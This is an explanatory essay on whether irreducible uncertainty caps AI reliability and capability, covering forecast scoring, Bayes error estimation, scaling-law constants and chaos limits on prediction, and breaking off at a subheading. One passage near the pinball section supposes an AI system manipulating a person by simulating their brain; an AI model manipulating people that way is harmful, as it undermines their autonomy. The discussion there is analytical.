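# Does irreducible uncertainty limit how reliable and capable AI can become?

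## The argument and the terms it uses

Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains after a predictor has made the best possible use of the information it has. It is familiar from weather forecasting, medicine and finance, where experts with good data still get things wrong. If no predictor can avoid certain errors, those errors might soon stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from becoming more reliable or taking on harder work. Some researchers believe that human experts already predict about as well as possible in fields such as political forecasting, which would leave AI little room to do better. Others expect AI to overtake people at nearly every task within a few years.

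For example, someone might ask a chatbot what a barrel of oil will cost next month. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, publishes such forecasts every month. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), completed on 3 September, forecast that Brent crude, the international benchmark, would average around $90 a barrel in the second half of the year. A month later, the EIA raised its forecast for the last quarter by $14, to $105, according to The Tribune's *US EIA raises Q4 oil price forecast to USD 105*. Then tanker attacks in the Middle East and the Black Sea disrupted shipping, and PortNews' *US energy agency sees Brent at $77 by late 2027* reports that Brent averaged $124 in October.

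The forecasters could not have known some of what moved the price. Their October edition used market inputs up to 1 October, so it left out the extra energy supplies that followed an announcement by the G7 group of large economies on 2 October. Whoever attacked the tankers had every reason to hide the plan, and the traders who bid up the price in the middle of the month were reacting to events that had not yet happened on the 1st. A more capable analyst or machine with the same inputs would have lacked the same information.

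Part of the miss may have been avoidable. The EIA had warned that prices would probably swing more than its forecast showed, and a better forecaster might have put more weight on further attacks. The size of the miss also depends on the period being forecast. Gulf News' *US crude oil production hits a record 14.3 million barrels per day* gives the agency's later forecasts of $104 for November and $99 for December, which would put the quarter's average at about $109, close to the early October figure of $105. As a forecast for October alone, $105 would have been off by $19.

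### Capability, reliability, calibration and the Brier score

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, including the hardest tasks it completes. Reliability is how consistently it does those things across repetitions, conditions and users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an airline's customer-service agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. Given the same refund request five times under identical conditions, the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice.

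Suppose approval is correct and each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success. The agent then gets at least one of five attempts right 99% of the time, and all five right only 8% of the time. Someone testing for capability would be interested in the 99%, but an airline that has to treat its customers alike would care about the 8%.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a measure of consistency. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 when the agent always succeeds, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.04 for the refund agent. It is also 1 when the agent always fails, because they deliberately left capability out of the measure. Two agents that each succeed on 60% of attempts can therefore have very different scores. One that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one with a 0.6 chance on every task scores 0.04. The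 first agent's owner can find out which tasks not to give it.

Consistency is only part of reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists four dimensions from Rabanser and colleagues: whether a system gives the same outcome when a task is repeated, how its performance changes when a user rephrases the request or a tool fails, whether it is correct when it is confident, and how likely it is to break its operators' rules.

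The question about confidence matters most for forecasting. It concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets an AI reviewer block any code change when it is more than 85% sure of a bug. After a month, the team discovers that the judgements the reviewer made with 90% confidence were correct only 55% of the time, and that it has blocked dozens of sound changes.

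A useful forecaster needs discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive than to the ones that do not. A reviewer that gives every change a 70% chance of containing a bug is well calibrated if 70% of them do, but it has no discrimination, so its forecasts don't help anyone choose which changes to check.

The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1:

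B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o the outcome and N the number of questions. Suppose a system has to say in early November whether Brent will average more than $100 in December, and answers 0.8. If the price does come out above $100, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets exactly 0.25. (Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the Brier score, so on their scale higher is better.)

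The Brier score, where lower is better, is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. One who says 0.9 can expect 0.25, and one who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. The forecaster who states the true chance does best, but still cannot expect a score below 0.21.

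That forecaster has no flaw to fix. Its calibration is perfect over many such events, and a machine could also be perfectly consistent by answering 0.7 on every run. Unavoidable error therefore limits how often a system can be right, but it doesn't prevent calibration or consistency, which are two of the things engineers mean by reliability. An airline can ask for an agent that treats identical requests identically and reports its uncertainty accurately, even when oil prices are hard to predict.

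No system can reach 100% accuracy on a task with unavoidable error, which also weakens a common objection to measuring reliability, that a capable enough system will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for a system with 100% accuracy, since it would be trivially consistent and could be certain of every answer, but they reply that present systems are nowhere near that accurate.

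### The four premises

The argument for a nearby limit on AI has four premises:

1. For many tasks, some of what determines the right output is unavailable when the output is due.
2. No amount of intelligence recovers missing information, so error on those tasks has a floor above zero.
3. The floor lies close to present performance.
4. Such tasks make up much of what capability consists of.

If all four hold, the reliability and capability of AI systems will soon level off.

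The claim that information is often missing is hard to dispute. On 11 February 2026, the EIA (2026) forecast that Brent would average $58 over the year. Military action that began on 28 February effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for nearly a fifth of the world's oil, and Brent averaged $103 in March, as Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* records. In its April outlook, the EIA assumed that the conflict would not last beyond that month. Forecasters need an assumption like this to produce a number, but it does not supply the information they lack. In August, the flow of oil through the strait was still well below normal. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* tells governments that hope to foresee events with AI that the same present can lead to more than one future, and that observers see even the present imprecisely and in part.

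A short proof shows that missing information puts a floor on error. Two Octobers could look exactly alike on the 1st, down to the last price, ship position and news report, and yet tankers could come under attack on the 10th in only one of them. A predictor that has only the information of the 1st receives the same input in both, so it gives the same yes-or-no answer and is wrong in one of them. Varying the answer at random does not help, because the randomness is unrelated to whether the tankers are attacked. A bigger model or more computation can improve how a predictor uses its input, but the input is still the same in both Octobers.

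The proof takes the available information as fixed. An intelligent system could get more by buying satellite pictures of ports or waiting a day for the G7's announcement, and its error would then have a different and probably lower floor. Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor given a stated set of information, so a claim about it means little unless it specifies that information. Not everyone uses "irreducible" this way. Zhou and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for irreducible randomness and call uncertainty that comes from limited information "epistemic", meaning that people could in principle reduce it. By their definition, uncertainty about the G7's announcement is reducible, although no forecaster with a deadline of 1 October could have used the announcement.

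Mathematics settles most of the first two premises. It leaves open how many tasks are of this kind, and whether the information in a particular task is really missing or forecasters have overlooked it. Even a complete proof that error floors exist would not show where they are.

The third premise therefore has to be tested against evidence. If an AI system has a Brier score of 0.22 on questions about world events and the best possible score is 0.21, the system has little room to improve. If the best possible score is 0.10, more than half of its present error is reducible. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the system's score alone. They also can't work out the best possible score from the events themselves, because each event happens only once. There was only one October 2026, with tanker attacks in it, so nobody can count how often the attacks would occur if that month were repeated.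 Researchers have to estimate the best possible score indirectly, for instance by checking whether better forecasters or newer systems keep outperforming the rest.

The fourth premise also depends on evidence, here about what useful work consists of. A chess position is fully visible to both players, and the statement of a mathematical problem together with known mathematics contains everything a proof needs. Errors in such work are reducible, however hard the work is. Predicting the price of oil is at the other extreme. Most jobs lie somewhere in between, depending on how much unforeseeable events affect the result. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. No one can predict every movement of the other drivers and pedestrians, but it may be much easier to predict whether the car will arrive safely, which is what the passenger wants to know.

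A system that acts can also recover from surprises, unlike a one-off forecast. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant whose search tool returns an error and whose next web page fails to load. It could not have foreseen either fault. A well-built assistant waits, tries again, switches to another search engine and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. The report takes longer, but the user still gets it. Anyone who argues that AI cannot do a task because it cannot predict what will happen has to show that the task leaves no chance to recover, or that the first mistake would be too harmful to recover from.

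So a person can accept that information is often missing and that error then has a floor, but still reject the conclusion if they believe that the floor is far below the error rates of today's systems or that most valuable work seldom runs into it. The conclusion requires both empirical premises to hold for a broad range of tasks, because a close limit in oil forecasting alone would hardly affect other work.

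*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of the limiting view. It argues that human performance is already close to the irreducible error in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, but it does not draw the full conclusion, since it accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI agents outperforming people at virtually every task within a few years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the third premise in particular and says the 2025 essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

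## What makes an error irreducible

To say how close AI systems are to a limit, researchers need to define the limit in a way that lets them calculate it. For yes-or-no questions, statisticians use the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the lowest expected error rate that any classifier can achieve. A classifier is any rule that turns each input into an answer, including rules that nobody has invented yet.

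If an event has probability p given the input, the best rule answers "yes" when p is above one half and "no" when it is below. It is then wrong with whichever probability is smaller, p or 1 − p. The Bayes error is the average of this over all the cases:

Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

An event with a 70% chance therefore contributes 0.3. The Bayes error is zero only if every input determines its answer. A Binghamton University researcher, writing in Stuff, gives the example of a model that receives only dogs' age, weight and height. It can probably tell every Chihuahua from every Great Dane, but an Alaskan malamute and a Doberman pinscher may have the same three measurements, in which case no rule can tell them apart. Noise has a similar effect. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists mislabelled samples and faulty measurements among the causes of overlap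 between classes.

### The floor on the Brier score

Forecasters who give probabilities face a floor too. If an event has probability p and the forecaster answers f, the expected Brier score is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast. It is zero when f equals p, which makes p the best forecast and p(1 − p) the best expected score. In the earlier example, where p = 0.7, the 0.21 is irreducible, and the forecaster who said 0.9 added a reducible (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

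The floor is highest, at 0.25, when the event has even odds, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. But p depends on the forecaster's information, so the floor can change as the forecaster learns more. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a signal sorts them into two equal groups, one 90% positive and the other 10% positive. The floor within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the floor for the whole task drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The table compares this signal with a weaker one and with complete information.

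| What the forecaster learns | Chance of the event in the two groups | Lowest error rate | Lowest expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A weak signal | 70% and 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| A strong signal | 90% and 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| The outcome itself | 100% and 0% | 0% | 0 |

The events are the same in all four rows. In general, extra information lowers the Brier floor by the variance of the revised probabilities, which is 0.4² = 0.16 for the strong signal. Because a variance can't be negative, extra information never raises the floor on average, but it can raise it for an individual event. For example, news that moves an event's probability from 10% to 50% raises its expected score from 0.09 to 0.25.

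The error floor therefore depends on both the task and its inputs. An AI system that can search thousands of news reports has a different floor from a human analyst who has read twenty of them, even if they answer the same question.

The Binghamton researcher's own work shows how easily people can forget that irreducible error depends on the inputs. His team used records of more than half a million students at Mexico's national university to predict who would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms were right about 80% of the time. Many students had identical grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other recorded features, yet some finished on time and some did not. This is good evidence that predictions from those records have an error floor above zero. But the researcher also mentions unemployment, deaths and pregnancies after the first year as likely causes of delay. A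 university that asked its students about such things every term would have better inputs and probably a lower floor. The study supports his suggestion that errors may be an inescapable consequence of how AI works, but only for one set of records, and it does not show that 80% is the best possible accuracy even with those.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, and epistemic, which comes from ignorance about it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. A gambler who knows exactly how a roulette wheel behaves still can't say where the ball will land. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a gambler who has to choose among several wheels without knowing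 how each one works. This gambler faces ignorance as well as randomness, and could reduce the ignorance by watching the wheels for a while.

Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman's widely cited 2021 survey of machine learning distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which can in principle be reduced, from aleatoric uncertainty, which cannot. The boundary between them shifts with what is known and modeled. People usually treat a coin toss as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact position, speed and spin could predict it better than chance. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that a model that tracks more variables can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen had already argued in the engineering journal *Structural Safety* in 2009 that the distinction depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how to reduce such uncertainty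 in practice, by measuring additional features and adding them to the input.

The G7's announcement of 2 October is therefore noise for a model that has only the data available on 1 October. Someone who asks what people could have found out in principle would call it a gap in knowledge. This choice of label doesn't change the lowest error a forecaster could expect to achieve on 1 October.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One is the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and the other is how much a forecaster would learn about the answer from knowing the hidden facts of the situation.

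A factory with two machines can illustrate Young's abstract counterexample. Machine A produces good and bad parts at random, with equal probability. Machine B has a hidden switch that makes its parts either all good or all bad, and someone set it once, with equal chances of either position. An engineer has to predict the quality of B's next part, but all the training data come from A. The engineer would learn nothing about the switch from a million more parts from A, but could learn its position from a single part from B. The uncertainty is due to ignorance, since anyone who knew the switch's position could predict the part's quality with certainty. Yet by the first definition it is not epistemic, because more of the same data can't reduce it.

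In a noisier version, the switch makes B's parts good either 90% or 10% of the time, the same probabilities as for the strong signal in the table. The engineer's Brier floor is 0.25 without knowing the switch's setting and 0.09 with that knowledge. The remaining 0.09 is aleatoric, while the 0.16 difference comes from ignorance that the engineer can reduce only by examining parts from B. A few dozen parts would be enough to remove nearly all of it.

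Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds. One is aleatoric, and the other two are epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. One could object that nobody takes the first definition so literally, and that "reducible" just means reducible by some data. Young replies that anyone who says this has conceded the point, because they then have to say which data. He also points out that some working software follows the literal definition, responding to high epistemic uncertainty by automatically collecting more examples like the ones it has. In the factory, that would mean testing more of machine A's parts.

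The difference between more data and different data matters a great deal to the argument about AI's limits. A developer who sees no improvement from ten times as much of the same data may have reached the lowest error that kind of data allows, but a new sensor or a single well-chosen experiment could still cut the error by more than half.

### How researchers estimate a floor

The formula for the Bayes error requires the true probability in every case, which people rarely know outside games of chance and simulations. Ishida and colleagues estimate the error by asking many people to label each item. If 40 of 50 people say that a picture shows an animal, they take p to be 0.8, and the picture counts as 0.2 in the average. The method needs no trained model, and once the labels exist, it doesn't need the pictures either.

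They tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Other researchers had already gathered about 50 human labels for each test image. They made four yes-or-no tasks from the ten categories, such as telling animals from artefacts. In all four, a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

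Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network beat the estimated floor because the test images resembled its training images. They tried a new set of images, and the network did worse but still beat the floor. The labels are a more likely explanation. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, and people then removed mistakes. The 50 people saw only the shrunken versions, which are 32 pixels wide, and were less sure what they were looking at. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against those people's answers instead, its error was level with the estimated floor or slightly above it. The network had reached, or nearly reached, the minimum error for predicting what a person will say about a blurry picture, which was higher than the minimum error for saying what the photograph shows.

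Their estimate for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, depends just as heavily on an assumption. They used reviewers' scores to estimate the lowest possible error rate in predicting which papers it would accept, and got between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. The calculation assumes that the official who makes each decision chooses at random, with odds set by the scores. Real officials have reasons, and someone who knew those reasons could predict borderline decisions better than the scores allow.

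Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, examine what happens when labels are scarce or distorted. With too few labels per picture, the estimated floor is too low. With only one, every estimated probability is 0 or 1, so the estimated floor is zero. For CIFAR-10, which has about 50 labels per picture, they prove that this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 under the earlier guarantee. But the Vision Transformer's error rate on the original labels was 0.05%, so the new guarantee still allows a bias several times that size.

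Ushio and colleagues also show that calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the Bayes error. In the example with the strong signal, a forecaster who ignores the signal and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half the cases turn out positive. Putting those forecasts into the formula would give a Bayes error of 50%, when the true figure is 10%. Forecasts of world events can mislead in the same way, because experts whose probabilities match the observed frequencies may still have missed available information. Ushio and colleagues offer a correction that works when the original probabilities rank the cases in the right order.

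Nobody can check such estimates directly on real data, because the true floor is unknown. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) instead add a known amount of error to the labels and examine how the estimates change. If the floor on a yes-or-no task is 5% and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the floor should rise to 14%. An estimator that doesn't reflect this increase is unreliable.

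### Why a plateau is weak evidence

Scores stop improving when error reaches an irreducible floor, but they can also plateau for other reasons, such as slow learning. The Binghamton researcher says that another percentage point of accuracy might take 100 times as much data. A team that only doubled its data would then see an almost flat line, even if its error were still some way above the floor. Young likewise says that a flat curve in his own statistical test cannot prove that more data would never help.

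Poor training can also hide the improvement that larger models are capable of. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of different sizes, varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, they could see no regular relation between size and performance. When they tried 256, performance improved so regularly with size that they could use the results to predict how well larger models would perform.

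Agreement between systems is also weak evidence that their errors are irreducible. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy version of his counterexample. During training, the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the uncertainty that other data could have removed stayed at 0.368 on the same scale. The networks had all learned to give the same hedged answer. If today's leading AI systems learn from similar data, they could level off at similar scores for the same reason.

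If one system scores clearly better than others on fresh cases with the same inputs, the others had not reached the irreducible floor. But no number of failed attempts to improve on a plateau can show that it is the floor.

### The constant term in scaling laws

Language models also have an irreducible error, which researchers have tried to estimate. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) describes this kind of loss as the sum of the data's entropy, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model, and the gap between the actual model and the perfect one.

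Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were infinite, and Hoffmann and colleagues said it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. They used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is now widely known by that model's name.

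Their fit gave E = 1.69, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. This means that even a perfect model would assign the actual next token a geometric mean probability of only about 18%. With the unrounded values, the formula gives a loss of about 1.92 for Chinchilla, which is 0.23 above E.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Members of the Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. With the new values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, which is 0.16 above E, so the apparent room for improvement is almost a third smaller than in the original fit.

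Better fitting doesn't solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard one. When they extended these curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns that if researchers fit a separate constant for each type of model, the constants can include the effects of other differences between the models and may not correspond to real limits.

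The data give some support to including a constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the results of six models with and without one, and leaving it out makes the fit's average squared error almost ten times as large. But the constant's size depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits models of computer code with two formulas, and the constant is substantial in the Chinchilla formula but near zero in a rival called Farseer. The paper suggests that Farseer may be closer to the truth for models that can read long passages, since a long enough passage is unique and has only one continuation in the data. This isn't convincing evidence of zero entropy, because whoever wrote the passage could still have continued it differently.

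More recent work treats the floor as a range. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, a different unit from Chinchilla's, and also tries values up to 0.638, the loss of the best model it measures, Kimi-K2-Base. About 7% of that model's loss is still reducible if the floor is 0.593, and none is if the floor is 0.638. Both values are for models given 512 bytes of text at a time, which is less than a typical page. With more text, the floor would be the same or lower.

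### Next-word loss and skill at tasks

Even if we knew E exactly, we would know little about what a language model can do. Most of the entropy of text comes from choices that don't matter for a task, such as which of several good words an author used or the name of a stranger's sister. A system can solve an equation correctly without guessing how a particular mathematician would have phrased the solution.

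Important skills can also have very little effect on the average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a hard piece of reasoning, and that a better model gives the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 1000, or about 0.002. The two estimates of Chinchilla's E differ by more than fifty times that amount.

Chinchilla is a real example of a small difference in loss accompanying a large difference in skill. The two fits predict that its loss should be 0.03 to 0.05 lower than that of Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and far less training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, which Hoffmann and colleagues report as an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher.

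A model's loss is related to its skill. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their size and design differ. If that holds generally, a model whose loss had reached E would stop gaining skill from further training on the same text. But we can't tell from this finding how much skill the model would have by then, or how much it would gain from each small reduction in loss along the way. Lourie and colleagues also cite their earlier result that performance improved predictably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks.

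## Imprecise and late information

Researchers can only estimate a language model's error floor, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind ordinary text. Some physical systems are easier to study. A bouncing ball follows simple laws, so researchers can calculate how quickly a small error in measuring its position ruins a prediction of where it will go. Accurate information can also be useless for prediction if it arrives too late.

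### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Two balls that start in almost the same place soon follow completely different paths, even though both obey the same laws. If the first measurement is wrong by a small amount ε, the prediction will be wrong by about εe^(λt) after a time t. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow. The prediction horizon T is the time at which the error reaches δ, the largest error the user can tolerate:

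T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives this formula with an extra constant inside the logarithm. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

A more intelligent predictor can't change λ, which is a property of the system. It may be able to reduce ε with better instruments, but every tenfold improvement in precision adds the same 2.3 Lyapunov times to the horizon. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, and argue that chaos therefore limits some abilities of any intelligence, however much computing power it has.

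How much this matters depends on the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts it at less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. For the churning of the Earth's mantle, it is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit any forecast people are likely to need.

Machine learning can predict some chaotic systems for a long time. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables, and the best predictions stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows about 26 billion times larger over that period, so by the formula the starting values must have been correct to about ten digits, which a computer simulation can supply but a weather station can't. Gilpin's result is good evidence that machines can learn from data how a chaotic system behaves, but measuring the system's present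 state is a separate problem.

Ganguly also sketches a proof that no reasoning system can work out its own prediction horizon in every chaotic environment. Even if the proof is sound, people can still estimate the horizon of a particular system by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, analyzes a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks, each with radius R = 2 cm, stand at least L = 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

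Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance ε. The ball then strikes the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least ε/R, and the reflection doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

2L/R × ε = 5ε

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball predicted to hit the middle of the disk may miss it.

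A camera that locates the ball to within 0.1 mm allows a useful prediction for three bounces. One that is 1,000 times more precise allows seven, because the extra precision adds about ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3 bounces. Another 1,000-fold improvement would locate the ball to about the width of an atom and allow 11. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits the prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

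AI Impacts concludes that even a superintelligence would face a low limit on how well it could play pinball, and that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a consistently good strategy. But professional players do very well. As AI Impacts acknowledges, they keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that score points and return it safely. Critics reply that the calculation is correct but describes a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't show how many points a player can score.

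### Control as a substitute for prediction

A player who can correct the ball's course doesn't need to predict 12 bounces. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm before every bounce and nudge it back with the same precision. The error then grows to only 0.5 mm before the next correction, and the machine can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. If it can correct the ball only every fourth bounce, the error reaches 6 cm and the machine loses the ball.

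The prediction horizon now limits how long the machine can go without adjusting the ball's path. In a real game, the flippers can't reach a ball between the disks, and using a magnet under the board would be cheating. AI Impacts (2023) says that an AI system could outperform people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic areas.

Sometimes control requires no prediction. A pendulum will stay upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, even though nothing measures which way it is about to fall. Weather is harder to control because it involves far more energy and its disturbances come from everywhere. AI Impacts says weather can be partly controlled, for example by seeding clouds, but that anyone trying to do so would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew.

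The same page applies the chaos argument to people. If the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original after about a second, so an AI system trying to manipulate that person couldn't use a simulation to predict the whole conversation. This is a reasonable argument against plans that depend on a long chain of exact human reactions, but a weaker one against ordinary persuasion, because a persuader can listen to each reply and change tactics. AI Impacts also acknowledges that much of human behaviour may be statistically predictable or may not depend on chaos.

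Some unpredictable systems can therefore still be managed through control or avoidance. These methods don't help someone whose only task is to forecast, such as a meteorologist with no influence over the weather.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, although many people attribute it to Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory. Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate suggested that forecasts would lose their value after about two weeks.

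Lorenz's 1969 argument led to a stricter limit. If errors always doubled in five days, better instruments could always extend the forecast. In Lorenz's model, however, errors grow faster at smaller scales and spread to larger ones. Suppose an error takes a week to spread from regional weather to the whole globe, half a week to reach the region from the next smaller scale, a quarter of a week at the scale below that, and so on. Even an infinite number of these steps takes only 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes the result as a time horizon that stays fixed however small the initial uncertainty.

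According to Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny errors can make a simulated cloud pattern completely different within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread until they affect weather across the planet.

Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes. They cite later simulations that put the limit of weather prediction at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 days in the tropics. Today's forecasts fall short of that, but the butterfly effect is not yet the main reason. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it becomes the main problem only when errors in the starting data fall to about 10% of their present size.

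In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. They count a forecast as useful if its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. If the limit is 15 days, useful forecasts could still be extended by nearly six days.

#### A test with hindsight

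Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, and compared it with what had happened. Then they calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this over longer and longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. After ten days, the average error was 86% lower than with the original starting conditions, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of these times, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful for 27.5 days.

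A real forecaster couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that some starting conditions let a model produce good forecasts well beyond two weeks. They leave open whether anyone could find those conditions in advance.

It is also unclear what the changes corrected. If they had only brought the starting conditions closer to the truth, they should have helped other good models too. Four days into the forecast, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. This comparison is slightly biased against the new starting conditions, since Pangu-Weather can't use all the variables that Vonich and Hakim adjusted. Still, much of the improvement seems to have come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

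*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up, supports that interpretation. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by about the same amount. We therefore can't tell from a better forecast alone whether the original problem was the starting data or the model. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, so at least some of the corrections to the starting data may be real.

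#### The missing butterfly effect

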